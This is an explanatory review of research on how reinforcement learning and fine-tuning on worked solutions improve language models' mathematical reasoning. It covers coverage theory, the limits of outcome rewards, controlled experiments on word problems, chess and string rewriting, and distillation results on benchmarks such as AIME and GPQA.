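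The trials on real mathematics problems are harder to interpret. For GSM8K, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on half of the training problems, with the working included in only 5% of them. This fine-tuning stood in for pre-training. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with all the working. GRPO on the other half of the problems then closed the gap with comparatively few samples, and responses grew longer, as they had with parity. But accuracy kept rising past that of the model fine-tuned with all the working, and the final solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that the model was by then drawing on its original pre-training, in which case only the first part of the rise supports the explanation drawn from the parity experiments.

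For the MATH experiments, the researchers used Llama models that Meta had already post-trained. The models fine-tuned on the least step-by-step working gained the most from reinforcement learning in relative terms, which fits the theory. However, the researchers believe Meta had trained these models heavily on MATH before release, so the gains may partly reflect that earlier training.

Parity is also an unusually favourable case, because the long form is always right. Suppose that long attempts succeed with probability q and short ones with probability g, and that these rates stay fixed. Keeping only correct attempts then multiplies the odds of the long form by q/g in each round. This factor is 2 in parity and very large in multiplication, since a guess at a ten-digit product almost never succeeds. If q is smaller than g, the factor is below 1 and the model becomes more likely to answer immediately.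 This was the case for the largest GPT-2 model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which did worse when it wrote out a solution first. By this reasoning, rewarding correct answers in 2021 would have taught that model to show less working. For the reward to favour longer solutions, the model's individual steps first had to become more reliable, which better training text could achieve.

### Coverage

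A broader theory replaces the fraction p with coverage, the probability that a model gives to good responses of any kind. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as that of the training data:

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], for responses y drawn from π

This is the share of reference responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower is better. If a solution has probability 1/10 in the data and 1/1,000 under the model, the ratio is 100, so the solution counts as missed at N = 50 but not at N = 1,000.

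N corresponds to the number of attempts allowed. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward is simply right or wrong, this is the same as pass@N. Chen and colleagues proved that a small Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well, up to constant factors.

They also showed why next-token prediction tends to give good coverage. If a model makes a training example 1,000 times too improbable, its total loss on that example is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. A model that minimises the loss over the whole data set therefore cannot make many examples this improbable. For some classes of model, the resulting bound on Cov_N hardly depends on response length, although the loss summed over a whole response can grow in proportion to that length.

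However, a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task, the distance between model and data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than that distance did. The checkpoint with the lowest pre-training loss may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

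### The base model barrier

Reinforcement learning needs coverage because it learns from successes. With a right-or-wrong reward, the basic algorithm learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem with probability α needs 1/α attempts on average to produce its first success.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) turns this into precise bounds for a model that chooses each of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, where N is now the length of the response. If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, a variant of the standard algorithm can raise that probability to 1 − ε with a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε. For a model that guesses at random, α is 1/kᴺ. In one of the paper's experiments, k = 32 and N = 128, which gives more than 10¹⁹² possible responses.

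To bring the average error rate over many problems down to 5%, training has to succeed on all but the hardest 5%, so the amount of training needed depends on the value of α at the edge of that group. The researchers call this value the likelihood quantile. They proved that in the worst case, any algorithm that sees only outcome rewards needs an amount of training of at least about one over the likelihood quantile, which can be exponential in N. More pre-training does not easily avoid this, because in their worst case a base model with enough labelled examples to escape the exponential requirement could already solve nearly all the problems without reinforcement learning.

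Process rewards, which score the steps of a solution, can greatly shorten the search for a correct response. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits can take 10,000 tries if it opens only when every dial is right. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 40 tries would be enough. Similarly, checking a response after every token reduces the worst-case search from about kᴺ reward checks to about Nk, which is 4,096 for k = 32 and N = 128.

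In an experiment with these values, the inputs came from 32 clusters, and for 4 of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training on process rewards raised the probability for those four clusters, but training on outcome rewards never did. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found that both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B failed to solve some MATH problems in 64 attempts, though 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of success from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

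The barrier is probably lower in real mathematics than in the theorem. The theorem allows exactly one correct response per problem, whereas a real problem has many correct solutions and an answer checker accepts any text with the right final answer. The relevant α is therefore the total probability of all accepted responses. The lower bounds also show only that some collections of problems are this hard. When problems share methods, success on easy ones may raise α on harder ones. Process rewards also help less in practice than in the theorem, which assumes a checker that is right about every partial solution.

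### Losing coverage during training

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the base model needs at most about six attempts on average to find the best response. The model is then trained with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO, using exact gradients to rule out sampling error. The average reward rose steadily, but the probability of the best response fell almost to zero. Progress then stalled, and the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grew exponentially in 1/√ε.

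The probability of the best response can fall even as the average reward rises. Suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and has probability 1/6, another earns 0.9 and has probability 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many responses that earn 0. The average reward is about 0.62. REINFORCE raises the model's score for a response in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. This product is 0.064 for the best response and 0.142 for the runner-up, so the runner-up's score rises more than twice as much, which lowers the best response's probability.

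The example depends on partial credit. On a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one cannot rise while the other falls, and this kind of coverage collapse cannot happen. It could happen with graded rewards, such as the one in the Llama trials, which gave some points for a correct answer in the wrong place. Across many problems, the average reward could also rise while the success rate on some of them fell, but the theorem does not cover that case.

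Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence, but Huang and colleagues proved that this does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak to allow improvement, and in their example it strongly counteracts the collapse only once the best response has become exponentially rare.

They instead measure the penalty from a recent version of the model and reset this reference regularly. The penalty can then be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement. If each round comes close enough to its target, every intermediate model produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did on most prompts. They proved that when training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, several algorithms with such resets, including simplified forms of GRPO, avoid the exponential scaling.

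### Whether the data contain the solutions

The positive results assume that the training data include good answers. Tsilivis and colleagues suppose that the data contain correct worked solutions, even if they are rare, and Chen and colleagues suppose that good responses have at least some minimum probability in the data. This is realistic for school and competition mathematics, because people post worked solutions online. Minerva's results are consistent with the assumption, since repeated sampling found correct solutions to most MATH problems, often enough for outcome rewards to reinforce them.

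No training data contain the solution to an open problem, but a model can still give a new solution a workable probability if its steps resemble steps in other solutions. If a proof needs 50 steps and the model takes each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole proof has a probability of about 1 in 200. At 0.5 per step, it is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Coverage of new problems is therefore extremely sensitive to the reliability of single steps, and a moderate improvement in pre-training could make a hopeless problem learnable. The theorems assume a starting probability and do not predict how well a model will combine familiar steps in a new order.

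## Controlled experiments: models trained on tasks built for the purpose

To find out whether reinforcement learning taught a model something new, researchers need to know what the model had already learned. They rarely know this for public models, because developers disclose only part of the training text. A model that solves an unfamiliar problem after reinforcement learning may have combined known steps in a new order, or it may have seen a similar solution before.

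Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training small models from scratch on tasks they generate or select. They know what the model saw at each stage, can change one factor at a time, and can often check every step of a solution with a program. In some of these experiments, reinforcement learning led models to solve problems that they had almost never solved before, even in a hundred or more attempts. Whether it did so depended heavily on what pre-training had covered and how hard the training problems were.

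### Word problems of known length

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems and solutions. For each problem, a program creates a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It then chooses the numbers and a setting, such as a zoo or a group of schools, and writes the question with a full solution. The researchers measure a problem's difficulty by the number of operations.

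One problem asks how many high schools Evervale City has. The city has 22 schools, with two more elementary schools than high schools. The rest are medical schools, and the model has to work out from the numbers of schools in two other cities that there are 16 of them. If x is the number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

Another program compares each solution with the original network. It accepts a solution only if the model derived every required quantity from the right inputs, calculated each value correctly and gave the right final answer. This nearly eliminates the lucky guesses that make large-k scores on ordinary tests hard to interpret.

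Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems of this length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems, with separate runs for different ranges of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range it used for training. The base model's pass@128 was already close to 100% there, so it had little room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked poorly, and the reward soon stopped rising.

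Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. It consists of problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. This range matters partly because GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, so the answers provide no signal when all attempts succeed or all fail. With six attempts per problem, all six succeed 94% of the time if the model's success rate is 99%, and all six fail more than 99% of the time if it is 0.1%. At a success rate of 20%, about 74% of problems produce both successes and failures.

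As the model improves, some problems become too easy, and others that were out of reach can become useful for training. The researchers therefore recommend re-testing the problems periodically and replacing those that are now too easy.

Pre-training also affects how much reinforcement learning can add. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pre-training and kept the reinforcement learning the same. When these problems made up about 20% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A larger share gave better final scores but a smaller gain from reinforcement learning, because the base model was already better.

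### How much prior exposure a new setting needs

The same researchers tested whether a model could transfer a skill from one setting to another. Pre-training included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. The school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations.

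At 0% and 0.1%, the model failed to learn the longer school problems. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60 points. The model had not seen a long worked solution about schools at any stage of training. It apparently combined what it knew about short school problems with methods it had learned from zoo problems.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold. Even 0.1% of this pre-training data is 10 million tokens, far more than many specialised topics would have in a corpus of that size. The kind of exposure also matters. When school problems made up 0.1% of pre-training but had up to 20 operations, performance on them improved substantially after reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone.

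The mix of problems in reinforcement learning mattered too. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning produced little transfer if 0% or 1% of its own data was school problems. At 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. A small amount of pre-training data from a new setting can therefore help a model learn that setting later, even if it doesn't make the model good at it right away.

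### Mid-training and rewards for correct steps

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write many attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimate its cost in mid-training tokens as

T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each and L the maximum length in tokens. With six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens.

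They used this estimate to compare different ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The mid-training data consisted mostly of worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning used problems from the same distribution. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

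Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better on longer problems. The advantage of combining the two shrank as the budget grew. At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, although the combination still had the best pass@1. Mid-training may therefore mainly save computation by giving the model solutions it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

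The researchers also tried rewarding correct steps. In one version, the final answer counted for 20% of the reward and the share of correct steps for 80%. Adding step rewards raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in the structure of the solutions. Some improvement was likely, because a solution passes the test only if every step is correct. The program that checked the steps was exact, which is rarely possible for mathematics written in ordinary language.

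### Chess

Generated word problems are much more uniform than human writing. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used chess, which has plenty of human games and in which a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess, leaving out any game that contained a position from the puzzles used later for training or testing.

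Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations, as moves without words, before choosing one. In the final stage, GRPO rewarded a model only if it found every move in a puzzle's unique solution. The researchers ran 36 combinations of model size, length of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

A model's loss at the end of pre-training predicted its pass@1 after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 for small amounts of reinforcement learning and 0.99 for large amounts, with lower loss going with better play. The researchers summarised the relationship as

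R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C is the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. f is the expected score when C equals C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

More pre-training lowered the loss, which raised f. It also raised g, so models with longer pre-training improved faster. Model size had a smaller effect on g. The formula applies only while scores are still rising steadily, since no score can exceed 100%. Across these runs, the loss predicted pass@1 well, although in theory a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage.

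For models larger than 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 and sometimes reduced it slightly, while additional pre-training often improved it. To see why, Shen and colleagues examined how the probabilities of individual moves changed.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed. In one hard puzzle, the correct move rose from near the bottom to first place, but a wrong move kept a substantial probability.

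A model can still choose a move that has a probability below 5%. If the probability is 4%, the model has a 48% chance of choosing the move at least once in 16 attempts. These discoveries are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning found moves the model could not have produced before. They do show that reinforcement learning did more than favour the moves the model already ranked first. The researchers tried to reproduce the change by sharpening all the earlier probabilities in the same way, but the fit was only moderate.

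Reinforcement learning also improved the written continuations, mainly in breadth. The models considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but their maximum search depth stayed about the same, and they still had trouble finding long sequences.

Shen and colleagues also checked their main result on mathematical text. They pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning with problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection. Checkpoints with lower loss again reached higher scores, and those with more pre-training improved faster. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. However, the check used only one model size. It also measured only pass@1, so it cannot show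 whether reinforcement learning brought out rare solutions in mathematics too.

A second chess study shows that good play does not guarantee sound reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning data. Training a model to predict the best move directly gave the strongest play after reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave similar strength and more consistent reasoning. An outcome reward alone does not distinguish these two models, because both find good moves.

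### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pre-training a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint in three separate ways: with reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

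After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although its post-training data contained no worked solutions. However, high-quality mathematical data made up about 20% of the pre-training text.

The 18% is also a best-case result. A blog post on an earlier version of the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), says that results for early checkpoints depended strongly on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The researchers tried four seeds for these checkpoints and reported the best. Some of the other runs did not improve on the base model, even though their training rewards looked almost the same. The instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens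 of pre-training.

On MATH, which was harder, reinforcement learning improved scores by 5% to 10% but never matched supervised fine-tuning, according to the blog post. In the later paper, pre-training a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on the same text raised scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. As with Minerva, better text helped more than a bigger model. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger, enough to match fine-tuning.

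When the researchers compared 5 attempts per problem with 64 on grade-school problems, the final scores were similar. Using 64 attempts made better use of each problem, but using 5 took less computing early in training.

These experiments also suggest that the starting point determines whether reinforcement learning improves pass@k. Bansal and colleagues found that pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K both rose when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base checkpoint. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint first, pass@1 still rose during reinforcement learning, but pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less for it to discover during reinforcement learning. The chess models had also been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why their pass@16 hardly changed.

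Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 from a weak starting point, but fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions to each problem improved coverage more, giving a higher pass@32. Although such data take a lot of resources to produce, the comparison shows that the model could still learn useful methods from solutions it had not found for itself.

### Combining known skills

Reinforcement learning might help a model solve longer problems by making each step more reliable or by teaching it new ways to combine steps. Yuan and colleagues tested the second possibility directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using an artificial task in which a model has to combine functions. According to Zhang and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning could handle new combinations that the base model could not.

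Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, isolated the effect of more reliable steps. They started from public Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so they did not control the pre-training data. But they invented the notation and rules of the tasks to make memorised answers unlikely. One task encodes movements along a line as numbers in base 7, with the letters a to g standing for the digits 0 to 6. "Forward ad" means 3 steps forward and "back ef" means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or "back ec".

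Reinforcement learning used only problems with one operation, while the test problems had two to five. If the steps succeed independently, raising each step's success rate from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from 0.24% to 17%, without any training on five-step problems.

The results broadly fitted this explanation. The original models had failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of these problems reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. Accuracy on individual steps also predicted accuracy on whole solutions well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

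Wang and colleagues describe this as a new capability, but 128 attempts may be too few to show that. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 73% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. For such a model, training would improve only reliability, though that still matters a great deal in practice.

Training improved most single-step skills, but the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some they had already mastered. Qwen lost much less. The algorithm maximises the average reward, so a large gain on some problems can outweigh a loss on others.

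Better single steps cannot explain every result. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow it to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pre-training data contained only single replacements like these, one after another.

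During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter in at most 256 tokens. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether each replacement was valid. For the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The model first got better at the original replacements and only later began to use valid shortcuts often. It reused many of these shortcuts on different problems.

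This is stronger evidence for new behaviour than an increase in pass@1, because the researchers knew that the pre-training data did not contain the shortcuts. However, the difficulty came from the limit on length. The original rules were still enough to solve every problem if the model had more space, so it learned to compress a method it already had. In the parity model, by contrast, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by making solutions longer.

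Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, because a solution can reach the right letter despite a bad step, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole solution. GRPO also uses the failed attempts. If a bad step appears in half of the successful attempts at a problem and 80% of the failed ones, GRPO makes that step less likely, whereas fine-tuning on the successes reinforces it.

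A test on a public model, Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result. After GRPO training on simplifying logic circuits, the model could find valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 before training. It also applied the shortcuts to new variables and used one kind of shortcut that the training problems had never required.

### From small models to large ones

Controlled experiments can settle claims about what is possible. The results on longer word problems and string rewriting contradict the claim that reinforcement learning can never raise success at large k. Comparing runs that differ only in pre-training gives direct evidence that pre-training affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Such experiments are much less informative about the size of these effects in the models people use.

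The largest model pre-trained from scratch in these studies had 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 400 times as many. Shen and colleagues caution that their trends may change at larger scale and that their numerical results are not predictions for language models. Their chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world. A scientific problem may require a fact that appears only a few times in the training data, and a model cannot make up for a missing fact by combining steps it has practised well.

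Real mathematics also lacks a simple measure of difficulty. The generated word problems use four arithmetic operations, so a problem that needs 12 operations can be ranked as harder than one that needs 10. A competition problem may have a three-line solution and still be hard because it depends on an unusual idea. Developers can still look for the edge of competence by measuring how often a model solves each problem, but solve rates don't show whether a failure comes from a missing idea or from several unreliable steps.

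Clean training data may also make the results look better. Every worked solution in the generated word problems was correct, while ordinary text contains mistakes, gaps and conflicting notation. A model might need far more than 1% exposure to learn a skill from ordinary text, or far less if it has already learned related skills elsewhere. Testing this would require adding errors and irrelevant text to the pre-training data while keeping the problems the same.

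## Training trials: fine-tuning on worked solutions

The simplest way to improve a model's mathematics after pre-training is to train it to reproduce worked solutions. In 2021 people wrote these solutions, in datasets of a few thousand, but language models now write most of them. In 2025, two research groups raised a model's AIME score to 50% or more by training it on at most a thousand solutions. That is probably too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so much of the ability must have come from earlier training.

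### The method

Each training example pairs a problem x with a response y, which contains the steps and then the final answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the loss for one example as

L_SFT(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is summed only over the tokens of the response, so the model reads the problem but is not trained to predict its wording. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's output and computed the loss only on the reasoning and code. Every token in the response counts equally, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the solution steps.

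Cobbe and colleagues' model was about four times as accurate on GSM8K when trained on worked solutions as when trained on the answers alone. Removing the steps takes away most of the text the model could learn from and also forces it to answer immediately. The experiment does not show how much each of these effects contributed to the difference.

Fine-tuning on more worked solutions improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on different fractions of the GSM8K training set. Each doubling of the data added a roughly constant number of points, and models with better pre-training gained less per doubling. With the full set, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 11.0% with few-shot prompting to 35.9%, and the 33-billion-parameter model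 from 35.6% to 54.6%. The smaller gains for better pre-trained models fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems helped PaLM but not Minerva.

### Solutions from the model itself

A model can produce its own training data if the developer has problems with known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this procedure:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and have it attempt every training problem.
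2. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, give the model the answer as a hint and have it try again. Keep the solutions that reach the answer, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the solutions kept, then repeat from step 1 with the new model.

They tested it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its GSM8K score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on all the answers without steps. The final model had trained on solutions to only 28.7% of the problems, because it could not solve the rest. Hints added 0.6 points on GSM8K but helped much more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round.

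Yuan and colleagues used a simpler version, called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions and then sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem. They discarded any with a wrong answer or calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on both the human-written and the sampled solutions.

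For a small example, take the GSM8K problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. Suppose a model makes eight attempts:

| Attempts | Equations | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Keep one |
| 2 | 2 × 12 = 24, 4 × 24 = 96, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Keep one |
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 98, 98 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Discard: wrong calculations |
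| 2 | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | Discard: wrong answer |

The round adds two solutions to the training set. If the model fails all eight attempts at a harder problem, the training set still has only the human-written solution to that problem.

In one trial, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, of which 5.25 were distinct. Training on them raised its score from 35.9% to 41.7%. Pooling solutions from several models gave roughly 13 distinct solutions per problem and raised the score to 49.3%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 were distinct and its score did not improve, so the variety of the solutions evidently mattered more than their number.

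### Solutions from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the solutions, and a usually smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce them. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists distillation and large-scale reinforcement learning as the two usual core steps in building a reasoning model.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show how distillation leads back to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The aim is to bring the student's distribution over whole responses, p_S, close to the teacher's, p_T, by minimising

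KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_y p_T(y|x) · [log p_T(y|x) − log p_S(y|x)]

The first logarithm depends only on the teacher, so training cannot change it. The remaining term is −Σ p_T(y|x) · log p_S(y|x), summed over every possible response. This sum has too many terms to compute, so developers sample a response ŷ from the teacher and minimise −log p_S(ŷ|x), the fine-tuning loss for that response.

In an early large trial, *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions as short Python programs, at a cost of about $3,600. They removed programs that would not run but did not check whether the answers were right. Fine-tuning on this data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K, and a model a tenth the size reached 63.1%. The last third of the data brought only marginal gains.

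DeepSeek applied distillation to much harder problems in 2025. It fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, 94.3% on the 500-problem MATH subset and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. It did significantly better on every test than a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model still benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions were a product of it.

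### A thousand selected solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how few examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer each one. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They selected 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

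The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. Training on a random 1,000 examples instead gave only 36.7% on the AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. The comparison is imprecise because the AIME score rests on 30 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using all the data runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. The researchers raised the AIME score to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning when it tried to stop, which made it continue.

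Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting scores in the two studies differ partly because Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled responses per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one greedy response.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100,000 problems and solutions from NuminaMath, an open collection, and its score fell to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to poorly selected reasoning. In a more controlled test, they used the same 500 problems and varied the quality of the solutions. Models trained on clearly organised solutions, which explained and frequently checked each step, scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than those trained on the most abbreviated solutions.

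A small training set can still take a lot of work to make. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong reasoning models to find the hard ones and to write many of the candidate solutions.

### Was the ability already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already given the model the ability to reason and that fine-tuning merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same model, states more firmly that the ability was latent in the pre-trained weights. The small number of examples supports this. A thousand solutions can show a model how to work at length and check itself, but they cover only a fraction of the theorems and techniques that AIME problems require. Yu and colleagues cite a more extreme result, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning.

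But the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, and its earlier training included a great deal of mathematics. Ye and colleagues tested how much this mattered by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same size and architecture, but its pre-training data contained weaker mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on the AIME and about 60% on the MATH subset, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model.

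This comparison is good evidence that most of the ability came from earlier stages of training, but it does not show that ordinary text was enough to produce that ability. Developers had been adding worked solutions to pre-training and mid-training data, so the 817 examples may have brought out what a model had learned from far more examples like them. The two Qwen models also had different post-training, which could explain some of the gap.

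Fine-tuning can achieve more than it did with a thousand examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, from the same Qwen generation, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after training on 800 times as many examples. The two models had different teachers, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference in scores.

### Larger open datasets in 2026

Yan and colleagues report the strongest results for a small model trained on an open dataset. They produced DASD-4B-Thinking by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, on 448,000 examples from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table compares DASD-4B-Thinking and a larger version with earlier models whose training data are also open. Scores are percentages.

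| Model | Parameters | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 | 7 billion | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7 billion | 30 million | 84.7 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| AM-Thinking-v1 (also used reinforcement learning) | 32 billion | 2.9 million | 85.3 | 74.4 | – |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 448,000 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 68.4 |
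| DASD-30B-A3B-Thinking-Preview | 30 billion | 105,000 | – | 86.7 | 72.3 |

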